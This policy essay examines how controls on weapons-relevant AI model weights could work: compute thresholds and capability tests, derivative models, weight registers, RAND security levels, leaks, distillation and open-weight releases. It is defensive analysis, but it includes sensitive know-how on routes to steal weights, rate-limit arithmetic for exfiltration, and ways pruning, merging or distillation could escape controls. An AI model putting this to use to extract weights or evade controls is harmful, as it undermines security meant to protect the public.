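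The small biological models would also need a separate trial with specialists, who are scarcer and more expensive than novices. Most novices could not use a protein-design tool, so it would pass a trial on novices even though it might save a trained virologist months of work.

A test also cannot rule out a danger that nobody thought of. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would use compute as the main trigger and capability tests to adjust the threshold over time. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) concedes that the discipline of evaluating frontier AI "is young". That is a reason to be cautious about giving a single result legal force, though the framework would make testing compulsory.

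### Fine-tuned, compressed, merged and distilled versions

A developer or a thief can produce a new version of a model in an afternoon, so a control that applied only to the original files would be nearly useless. Quantization compresses a model but leaves most of its abilities intact, so the quantized version should automatically be controlled too. The same goes for pruning, which deletes weights that contribute little. If the control depended only on parameter count, pruning a tenth of the weights from a model with 2.1 trillion would leave 1.89 trillion, below China's limit.

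Fine-tuned versions of a controlled model should normally be controlled too. A little extra training rarely removes dangerous knowledge from a model, even if it no longer appears in the model's answers. If a developer does remove it, they should be able to have the control lifted by passing a new test in which testers try to train the knowledge back in. Fine-tuning can also make an uncontrolled model dangerous, so any model given substantial further training on pathogens or toxic chemicals should require a test.

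Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and takes almost no computing power. For foreign-made weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security also kept control of versions modified by "other techniques", which probably include merging, although the rule does not name it. The obvious rule is to control any merged model that has at least one controlled parent. Otherwise a company could mix a controlled model with a harmless one and claim that the result was new. A merger of two uncontrolled models is harder to deal with, because a model that is good at virology and one that is good at planning experiments might be more dangerous when combined. A rule based on ancestry would not cover the merged model, so it could be covered only by a rule based on testing.

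Unlike fine-tuning, distillation copies no weights, and the new model may have a completely different design. An inspector with both files could often recognise a fine-tuned copy, since most of its weights have barely changed, but a distilled model might have no weights in common with its source. To cover distilled models, ECCN 4E091 counted some of the source model's training operations toward the distilled model's total, which requires honest records from the developer.

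Automatically controlling every model that learns from a controlled model's output would go much too far. AI-written text is all over the internet, so nearly every new model learns something from older ones. A company might also distill a weapons-capable model into a mathematics tutor that knows no biology. Exempting all distilled models would be just as bad, because a small model trained on thousands of answers about toxins might retain the dangerous knowledge. A sensible compromise would require a test when a developer deliberately trains a model on a controlled model's answers about biology or chemistry. The controlled model's provider might notice the unusual requests, but would not know what the customer did with the answers.

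### Compute first, then a test

Supporters of a compute threshold can reply that the rule is crude but checkable. A company either performed 10^25 operations or it did not, and a large training run leaves traces in chip purchases, electricity bills and data-centre records. Under a capability test, experts could argue for months about whether a model gave a novice enough help to matter. A criminal penalty also needs a line that a company can recognise before crossing it, and a company can't run a capability test until it has built the model.

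The reply is sound in principle, but what it describes does not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. Developers usually keep the figures secret for competitive reasons, and the surprise at Anthropic's disclosure suggests that outside estimates can be far off. Distributed training, which spreads the work over many smaller clusters, would make the traces harder to find.

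A mixed design uses compute only to decide which models to test. The California report similarly recommends that governments use compute thresholds, if at all, as an initial filter. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's framework would require independent tests for models trained with more than 10^25 operations and let the US government block or delay dangerous releases. The framework is mainly about releasing models, but the same sequence would work for weights. A developer would notify the government before a large training run, testers would examine the model, and its weights would become a controlled item if the testers found it weapons-capable.

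Once training passes the threshold, the developer should have to guard the weights as if they were controlled, because they are worth stealing as soon as the model is good, which may be weeks before a trial ends. A negative result would end this duty. Testers should repeat the trial after major further training or when new methods make existing models noticeably stronger.

This would answer part of Sacks's objection, because crossing the threshold would lead to a test and some months of extra security, not a permanent licence requirement. The exact threshold would also matter less. Setting it too low would waste testers' time on harmless models, but that is better than controlling all of them. A threshold that is too high would still miss dangerous models, so the government would need the power to order a test of a model below it, based on the model's training data or unusually high scores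 on biology benchmarks.

Testers would then be the scarcest resource. Resolution 1540 binds every state, but few governments could run a large trial with novices or assemble a panel of weapons specialists. Smaller states could adopt another country's findings, much as many already copy the supplier groups' control lists. But China would be unlikely to accept an American finding about a Chinese model, or to give American testers a version without safeguards to test.

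## How could weights be accounted for and protected?

Resolution 1540 requires states to account for related materials and to secure them. Nuclear inspectors account for material by measuring it and looking for a shortfall. This doesn't work for weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. A government could still keep a useful register of who holds the weights, where, and on which machines. Preventing theft would depend mostly on protecting the weights, and security specialists have done far more work on that than on accounting for them.

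### How nuclear accountancy works

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats a nuclear plant as one or more areas, and the operator keeps a ledger of everything that enters or leaves each area. At intervals, often once a year, the operator also measures everything inside. The time between two of these stocktakes is a material balance period. At the end of it, the operator calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

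Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg, ships 380 kg and then measures 119 kg. There should be 120 kg, so 1 kg is unaccounted for. Some difference is normal, since instruments are imprecise and material sticks to pipes. Inspectors judge whether measurement error can explain the missing kilogram. They also compare it with the "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which they can no longer rule out a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

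The method has limits even for plutonium. A plant that handles 5,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 50 kg, about six significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also relies on seals, cameras and inspections. Where the material comes in sealed items, such as reactor fuel assemblies, inspectors can count the items and check their serial numbers.

### Why the balance fails for weights

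Suppose a developer starts the year with three authorised copies of its weights, makes two more, deletes one and finds four at the end. The balance is 3 + 2 − 1 − 4 = 0, and it would still be zero if someone had made an unauthorised copy during the year.

The theft of even one copy of a model's weights is also a serious loss, because the thief then has the whole model. A plutonium thief, by contrast, needs several kilograms to make a bomb and could be caught while still collecting it.

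A stocktake would reveal that a physical drive was missing. This could matter at the most secure sites, where staff would carry weights between buildings on encrypted drives because the network connections are deliberately kept too slow to transfer them. Inspectors could number and seal those drives, much as they do nuclear fuel assemblies.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz replies that it is useful to learn which successful nuclear policies would not work for AI. Material accountancy seems to be one of them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply the nuclear comparison mainly to AI chips, whose location they want states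 to track. They propose guarding weights as states guard other sensitive information. This division is sensible because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

### What a register could record

| Record | What it would help with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Custodians, the people responsible for each copy | Gives investigators a short list of people to question after a leak | A custodian may be the thief |
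| Storage sites | Tells inspectors where to go | Someone may forget a backup |
| Authorised copies | Makes any other copy unlawful | Does not reveal that another copy exists |
| File fingerprints | Identify a seized file | Even a small change to the file defeats an exact fingerprint |
| Access logs | Show who opened or moved the files | An intruder may alter them |
| Chips allowed to run the model | Limit where an encrypted copy will work | Depends on the security of the chips |

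A file fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short number that a computer calculates from the whole file. The common SHA-256 method produces 256 bits whether the file is a photograph or two terabytes of weights. Identical files have the same fingerprint, and reconstructing a file from its fingerprint is practically impossible. A government could therefore register a model without holding a copy that someone might steal.

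Changing a single weight, compressing the model or fine-tuning it produces a completely different fingerprint. To recognise altered copies, an inspector would need to compare the weights themselves or look for a watermark, a hidden pattern the developer has put into the weights.

It isn't obvious what should count as a copy. A provider that runs a model on 5,000 servers, with each copy split across two, has 2,500 copies in memory at once, and software creates and deletes them as demand changes. Listing each one would be pointless, so a register could instead list the permanent files and the groups of servers that may load them. It should also include checkpoints saved during training, since late ones may be nearly as good as the finished model.

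Developers need much of this information for their own security. The US research organisation RAND recommends in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that developers keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, and calls this a prerequisite for many other protections. An attacker can steal the weights from a less secure extra copy even if the other copies are well protected.

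AI chips could help enforce the register. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that chips should prove their identity and the state of their software cryptographically before they receive sensitive data. A developer could then keep the weights encrypted and release the key only to registered chips. An encrypted copy would be useless elsewhere, and inspectors could count the chips able to use it. The paper cautions that commercial chips do not yet meet its requirements. Some of the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor, and commercial designs are not guaranteed to withstand physical attack.

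The US diffusion rule, issued by BIS, required approved data-centre operators to report their chips twice a year, site by site, including any they had lost, damaged or resold. They also had to keep records for five years. The rule did not require a similar count of model weights, but a regulator could have added one to the same report.

A complete national register would attract spies, because it would show where every copy is and who can open it. It would be safer for developers to keep the detailed logs and give the government only the fingerprints, sites and responsible custodians. Inspectors could check the logs on site. Developers should also have to report a suspected theft within hours, so that others can look for the stolen copy and fix the same weakness in their own systems.

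### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report grades defences by the attackers they are likely to stop. The benchmarks are cumulative, so each level includes the measures below it.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
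| 3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | Dedicated machines, interfaces that make copying harder |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, protection of weights while in use |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, which it sorted into nine groups. The methods include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, compromising suppliers, bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real organisations. The experts estimated how likely each type of attacker was to succeed, and considered eight of the methods feasible only for states. RAND stressed that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness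 in another. A developer with excellent software security, for example, can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Level 3 looks like the right minimum for Resolution 1540, since it is the lowest level meant to stop terrorist groups and insiders. Two objections are that a state that steals the weights might pass them on or guard them badly, and that attackers are improving. RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, before the AI models whose ability to find unknown software flaws alarmed the US government in June 2026. A criminal group with such a model might now carry out attacks that only a state could have managed then. Defenders can use the same models to find and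 repair flaws first, so it is hard to say who gains more. A law should therefore define the level by the attackers it must stop, and leave the list of measures to a standard that officials can update.

### Can anyone reach level 5?

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving level 5 was "currently not possible". It did not think anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

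The draft places the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and isolated from the developer's other systems. Only code that has passed tests and carries an approved digital signature may run there. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that even an undetected intruder could not extract the weights within a useful time. The rooms have double doors and shielding against radio emissions, and normally have no windows.

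The wider network around the enclaves has no external connections either. This suits a company that uses its model internally for research, the draft's main intended use, but not one that runs a chatbot for millions of customers.

RAND was more optimistic in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) than it had been two years earlier. It proposes level 5 data centres for running trained models and concludes that developers can build them now with proven technology. The design uses data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components work as intended. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make such centres unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

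The two RAND reports are compatible, because level 5 is much easier to achieve for a model with a few hundred known users than for a public product. A government could require level 5 for the most dangerous version of a model and accept a lower level for the public version. But if both versions share weights, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do, an attacker would target the less secure site.

Official standards are also on the way. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held a workshop in July with sessions on a RAND standard for level 3, the SL5 draft and a framework for securing AI data centres. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the same month, examines threats to these data centres and gaps in their security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that data centres for training frontier models are a distinct class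 of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place.

### The storage conditions in the diffusion rule

The 2025 diffusion rule shows what a legal duty to protect weights might look like. Companies that kept controlled weights abroad under its licence exception had to store them in a facility that met detailed security conditions.

The facility had to follow FedRAMP High, the strictest set of security controls that the US government applies to unclassified data in commercial clouds. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year, and BIS could see the result. The server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The weights had to be stored on devices that no other organisation used.

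Operators also had to vet everyone with unescorted access. The rule excluded people on US sanctions lists and people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another country under a US arms embargo. Anyone who had worked for a company from those countries needed extra checks. These checks suit a rule aimed at rival states, but they would do little to identify an American employee with extremist sympathies. The rule also required a programme to detect insider threats, which was more relevant to terrorism.

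As written, these conditions fall somewhere between RAND's levels 3 and 4. RAND lists dedicated devices at level 3 and FedRAMP High at level 4. But level 4 also calls for hardware-enforced output limits and four independent layers of security, and the rule required neither.

#### The six-month test

Operators had to decide how much data each interface to the weights needed to send out, and prevent it from sending more. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, it had to be limited to a narrow, well-defined set of operations, such as asking the model a question. The operator also had to review it thoroughly and secure it against extraction.

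Six months is about 15.8 million seconds. For a model of 2 terabytes, the limit is therefore

2 × 10^12 ÷ (1.58 × 10^7) ≈ 127,000 bytes per second,

or 127 kilobytes per second. If a thief could first compress the weights to a quarter of their size, it would be about 32 kilobytes per second.

If 100 researchers use a model at once and each receives 50 fragments of text per second, at four bytes per fragment, the total is 20 kilobytes per second, which is below both limits. At the same rate per user, a public service with a million simultaneous users would send out 200 megabytes per second, or 2 terabytes in less than three hours. A limit on total output therefore cannot protect a popular product, and its security depends on whether the interface can return anything except answers.

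This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed about rate limits. Some considered them an extremely useful protection that need not interfere much with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. Rate limits look much better for a research system with a few users than for a public chatbot.

The test does not specify whether to use the full or the compressed size of the weights, although the choice changes the limit by a factor of four. It also considers each interface separately. At the full size of 2 terabytes, five interfaces that each send 100 kilobytes per second would pass, because each would need 231 days to send the weights, but together they would need only 46. A better rule would use the compressed size and add up everything that leaves the site. This would be the closest equivalent to a nuclear material balance, measured in bytes instead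 of kilograms.

Output limits also give little protection to small models. A biological model with one billion weights takes up about 2 gigabytes, which would pass through a limit of 32 kilobytes per second in about 17 hours. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls frontier weights "uniquely defensible" because they are too large to memorise and hard to move secretly, but only the first advantage really applies to a small model. Thiergart and colleagues say that their hardware cap needs alternatives when a model is not much larger than its normal output.

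Nobody found out how well the conditions would have worked, because the government stopped enforcing the rule eight months before companies had to comply. A BIS notice had given them a year from publication, until January 2026.

### Developers' defences and known leaks

Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons. The company described more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold them. The standard was meant to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers, which is close to the purpose of Resolution 1540. But Anthropic did not claim that it would protect against sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company.

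In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security roughly equivalent to RAND's level 2 for models that could significantly help people make weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for some models that could speed up AI research. Level 2 seems too low for a weapons-capable model, since RAND designed level 3 to protect against terrorist groups and insiders. But DeepMind argued that strict security at one company achieves much less if other developers don't match it.

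Outside assessments are scarce, and a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force noted in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, that companies do not publicly state which level they have reached. The speaker estimated that most frontier developers were just completing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that some of the most advanced might have started on parts of level 4. This is one person's estimate and may be out of date, but it suggests that leading developers were not yet fully protected against the attackers who matter most for the resolution. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI have since contributed to the SL5 draft, which shows interest in stronger protection but not that either company has it.

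RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models among the most capable of their time. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them online. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked, saying that an employee of an early customer had released a compressed, watermarked copy.

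In both cases, the developer had given the weights to others, and someone with access passed them on. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in at the developer. A register would therefore need to include customers and research partners as well as the developer's own staff, and a different watermark in each recipient's copy could help trace a leak. But no register could have brought back either model once people had started downloading it.

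Known leaks are a poor guide to how often weights have been stolen, since a state that steals them has good reason to keep quiet. RAND notes that sophisticated intruders often remain undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Insiders and the cost of security

RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on limiting access to people numbering in the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or impractical. Better interfaces would ease this disagreement, because researchers can often run experiments on a model without being able to copy its files.

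The SL5 draft sorts staff into five grades by the access they need. Any operation on the weights must be approved by two people, at least one of whom is a custodian, the highest grade. Two authorised people must always be present in the secure area, and they must escort everyone else. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough at this level without government help.

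The guards and custodians are probably not the main expense. Keeping two people on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes

2 × 168 ÷ 40 = 8.4

full-time employees, before holidays and sickness. That is little for a company that spends billions on computing. The damage to research could cost much more. Under the SL5 draft, programmers could not write and test code interactively inside an enclave, and large transfers between enclaves would have to go by encrypted drive. This might rule out training one model across several distant data centres. Safety researchers would also work more slowly, since those who study a model's inner workings need direct access to its weights.

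Small developers and universities would find even level 3 expensive. They could rent space in a certified data centre instead of building one, although this would concentrate many models in a few places. If the duty covered only models that testers had found weapons-capable or had not yet tested, a university with a harmless language model would be exempt once the model had been tested.

The strongest economic argument for a legal duty is that security helps the public more than the company that pays for it. A developer that slows its research to protect its weights may lose customers to a less careful competitor. If the law requires the same of both, neither gains an advantage. This works only in countries that enforce the law, so a national duty could still put a country's developers at a disadvantage abroad.

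### Distillation and know-how

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without obtaining the weights. RAND includes this among its 38 routes of attack and suggests limiting how many requests a customer can make with the same credentials.

Users can easily get round such limits by using many accounts. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business customer could easily exceed.

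Limits on output don't help much either. If each of those 16 million answers took up 4,000 bytes, they came to 64 gigabytes in total, about 3 per cent of a 2-terabyte file. Spread over six months, this is 4 kilobytes per second, far below the limit in the diffusion rule's test.

Distillation poses less of a weapons risk than theft as long as the provider's safeguards work. A stolen copy contains everything the model has learned, but a distilled model is trained only on the answers the original gives. If filters block questions about producing a pathogen, the training data won't include answers to them. The new model might still learn to plan experiments and solve laboratory problems, and its developer could then add biological data from elsewhere. Providers can make distillation harder by checking the identity of large customers and looking for accounts that ask suspiciously similar questions.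 They should be especially careful with helpful-only versions, which would answer the dangerous questions.

Guarding the weights also doesn't protect the methods used to produce them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but its techniques are also in documents, messages and people's heads. An engineer can reveal an important idea over dinner. The paper identifies 44 ways such knowledge can leak, and describes carelessness and human spying as feasible routes even for weak attackers. A group that learns the methods still needs data, chips and skilled staff to train a comparable model, so protecting the weights can delay it considerably. Few terrorist groups could afford the attempt, but another company might succeed and publish the result.

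## What can a duty do about weights that are already public?

Registers, guards and output limits all depend on the developer controlling who holds the weights. Once a developer publishes them, most of the duties in Resolution 1540 have nothing to apply to. This is already a problem because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones and outscore human experts on tests of practical virology. States can still impose duties on companies that host such models or rent out chips, but controls on the physical ingredients of a weapon probably achieve more.

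### No custodian, site, exporter or recall

In late July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models. If a government had decided in August that the model was weapons-capable and put its weights on a control list, without the exemption for published items that the US and Chinese rules contain, it would have had to carry out the duties in paragraph 3.

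It would first have had to account for the copies. A register lists custodians, and by then everyone who had downloaded the model would have been one. Moonshot could not have named them all, because its licence, TechInformed reports, lets users modify the model and pass it on. A website's download counter records the number of transfers without identifying the people who made them, and it misses copies passed on by hard drive.

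CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates how little a developer knows about these copies. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not see or block CAISI's questions.

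Physical protection would have been pointless. The government could have ordered companies on its territory to put their copies behind guards and double doors, but anyone could still have downloaded the same file from a public website.

Export licensing depends on the exporter knowing where the item is going. A developer that publishes weights uploads them once, without naming a recipient, and people in other countries download them. Those people can give copies to others who have no connection with the developer.

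Paragraph 3 doesn't mention recall, but controls on dangerous goods often depend on it. Police who recover a stolen kilogram of plutonium have reduced the amount at large by a kilogram, whereas deleting one copy of a model achieves nothing if another survives. Suppose 10,000 people hold a copy and each independently deletes it on request with a probability of 99.9 per cent. The chance that no copy survives is

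0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. On average ten copies would remain, and someone could put any of them back online. Real holders would comply much less often.

A hosting site can take a page down in minutes, but mirrors in other countries and private copies remain. A takedown order that named only the original model would also leave modified versions online. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that its users were increasingly adapting existing models.

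Built-in refusals offer little protection, since people who hold the weights can remove them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, concludes that after release a developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. The institute also points out that users benefit from the same openness, because they can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model, and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or discontinue it. Customers who lost Fable 5 overnight in June 2026 would probably value that reliability.

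### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

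AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cyberattack tasks and almost seven on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Open-weight models from 2025 had been six to ten months behind. The gap does not seem to have closed since. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

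The estimated lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post using 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Public questions can end up in training data and inflate a model's score, so the longer estimate may be a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar problems.

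Together, these figures suggest a lag of four to ten months in late 2026. None measures biology or chemistry separately, and AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other fields.

Open-weight models have probably passed the level of capability that led Anthropic to tighten its security in 2025. Claude Opus 4, the model that prompted the change, scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6, a difference about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, and a general index may be a poor guide to capability in biology. But if Anthropic's doubts about Opus 4 were reasonable in 2025, similar doubts now apply to models that anyone can download.

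### What open-weight models know about biology

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, a model that the American start-up released in November, with 12 other open-weight models on tests of biological knowledge. Reflection ran each test three times on each model, with no tool use.

Three of the tests present a list of statements, typically four to ten, and give credit only if the model selects exactly the right ones. Even four statements allow 15 possible selections, so guessing would rarely earn more than 7 per cent. The fourth test, on research problems, asks for written answers. Three AI models marked these answers against notes by experts.

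| Test | Questions | Human reference score | Beam | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Practical virology | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

On the pathogen test, the standard error of Beam's score is about

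√(0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05,

or five percentage points. Beam's lead over the next four models, which were within one point of it, therefore means nothing, but chance can't explain its lead of 30 points over the human reference. All 13 models beat that reference, and the weakest scored 48.3 per cent.

The 13 include some modest systems. One is Meta's Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal device, according to Hedlin (2026), *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Another is GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 4.9 × 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the threshold in ECCN 4E091.

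Reflection also gave the models a computer-based DNA design task with ten targets. Eleven of the 13 models solved every target at least once in three attempts. Reflection cautions that a design could pass the automated checks and still fail in a laboratory, and that a supplier might refuse to make it.

GLM-5.2's virology score is close to GPT-6 Astra's, which OpenAI treats as weapons-capable. The question sets differ, so the scores do not show that the models are equally good. Open-weight models may nearly match closed models on this kind of knowledge, or the test may no longer distinguish between strong models.

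The results also fit another estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that the leading models already outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work in biology and chemistry. It put open-weight models four to eight months behind, so one would expect them to reach that level during 2026. Reflection's figures suggest they have in biology, but there is less public evidence about chemistry.

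In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so some of the detailed answers may have been useless.

Knowledge tests also don't show whether a novice with the model could produce anything. Reflection judged that Beam would have only a "Limited" effect on the risk of biological weapons. High scores don't contradict this, because one more model adds little when a dozen similar ones are already public. But developers of closed models rely partly on similar tests when they treat their products as if they could help someone make weapons, so it would be hard to accept their precaution and dismiss the same kind of evidence about open-weight models.

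### Is control futile once similar models are public?

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the end of the June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how hard it is to sustain a restriction while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. An article in Just Security similarly argues that export controls may delay China, but are unlikely to succeed when innovation spreads through open releases and the communities that adapt them. If this is right, guarding a closed model burdens its developer without protecting anyone.

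The argument is sound for any model that public ones already match, but much weaker for more capable models. A terrorist group can already obtain published weights, but stolen weights could give it capabilities that no public model has. Suppose a developer finishes a closed model in January that can coach a novice through a step no public model explains well, and open-weight models take seven months to catch up. If the weights stay secure, the group must wait until August for that help. If someone steals them in February and passes them on, the group gets it six months earlier.

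AISI calls this delay "preparation time" when discussing cyberattacks. The delay is less useful against biological weapons, because a vaccine stockpile or a new law on DNA orders can take years, while a software company can fix a flaw in days. Seven months would still be enough to update a screening database, and fewer people have the ability while the delay lasts.

The lag between closed and open-weight models could also grow. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in two closed models from April 2026, and said its results do not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. Securing closed weights is most useful just after such a jump, while open-weight models still lag.

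The disagreement depends largely on how much more help an attacker could use. If public models already tell a novice everything useful that a model can explain about a known pathogen, a stronger model adds little to that danger. But designing a new weapon takes world-class specialists, and Anthropic does not think even Mythos 5.1 can replace them. A model that could would be well beyond what public models offer now. Controlling weights may therefore do little to prevent some of the help that concerned developers in 2025, but still be worthwhile for the next models.

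### Does restriction push risk out of sight?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, objects instead that restricting access without "governed alternatives" (supervised ways to use similar models) mostly moves the risk. He argues that people turn to informal channels, countries become more dependent on foreign clouds, and demand shifts to providers outside Western rules. Authorities then see less of what people do with AI, while the danger may be as great as before.

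Gomes notes that US authorities dismantled a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

The June 2026 directive may have influenced when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and how it marketed the model, but it cannot have caused Z.ai to develop it, because training a model like GLM-5.2 takes months. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and marketed it on the promise of borderless access. CAISI dates the release to 16 June, four days after the directive. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

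A more basic reply is that running downloaded weights is the least visible way to use AI, because someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with any provider. If a restriction on downloads sent that person to a hosted service, even a foreign one, the provider would at least have logs. Chip smuggling is also evidence only that buyers with money can evade a ban, and some would-be attackers have neither the money nor the contacts.

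Gomes makes a stronger case on behalf of poorer countries. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors that AI normally runs on. For many of the others, a small downloaded model is the main way to have AI that a foreign company cannot switch off. But open weights do not guarantee independence. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China gives models away to sell the technology around them and create dependency.

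Gomes also points out that restricting open weights would not stop users from removing safeguards from closed models that providers let them fine-tune. But the provider can inspect the training data, test the fine-tuned model and close the user's account. MacCarthy (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Gomes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Since safeguards can fail in both kinds of model, MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt open ones from safety requirements.

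The displacement argument is a weak objection to a duty to guard closed weights, because the duty would not take a model away from anyone. Hosted access would continue, and Gomes himself accepts that supervised alternatives keep more activity where authorities can audit it. The argument is stronger against a ban on models that people already use.

### Hosting sites and cloud providers

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work, though "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a step that nearly everyone must take and that a few companies control. Downloading from a popular site or renting a powerful server might qualify, but copying a public file does not.

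MacCarthy believes that hosting sites and cloud providers would make a ban on dangerous open-weight models enforceable. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. A ban would push the model underground, where ordinary companies and users would not go looking for it. MacCarthy compares this to gun control, which reduces harm even though some criminals keep their guns.

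A ban on guns gradually reduces their number, but a banned file can still be copied easily, so the comparison is inexact. Illegal images, another of MacCarthy's examples, are a closer parallel. Removing them from mainstream sites makes them harder to find but has not eliminated them. Where the concern is weapons, similar removals would stop curious or careless people, but a patient attacker would need to find only one remaining copy.

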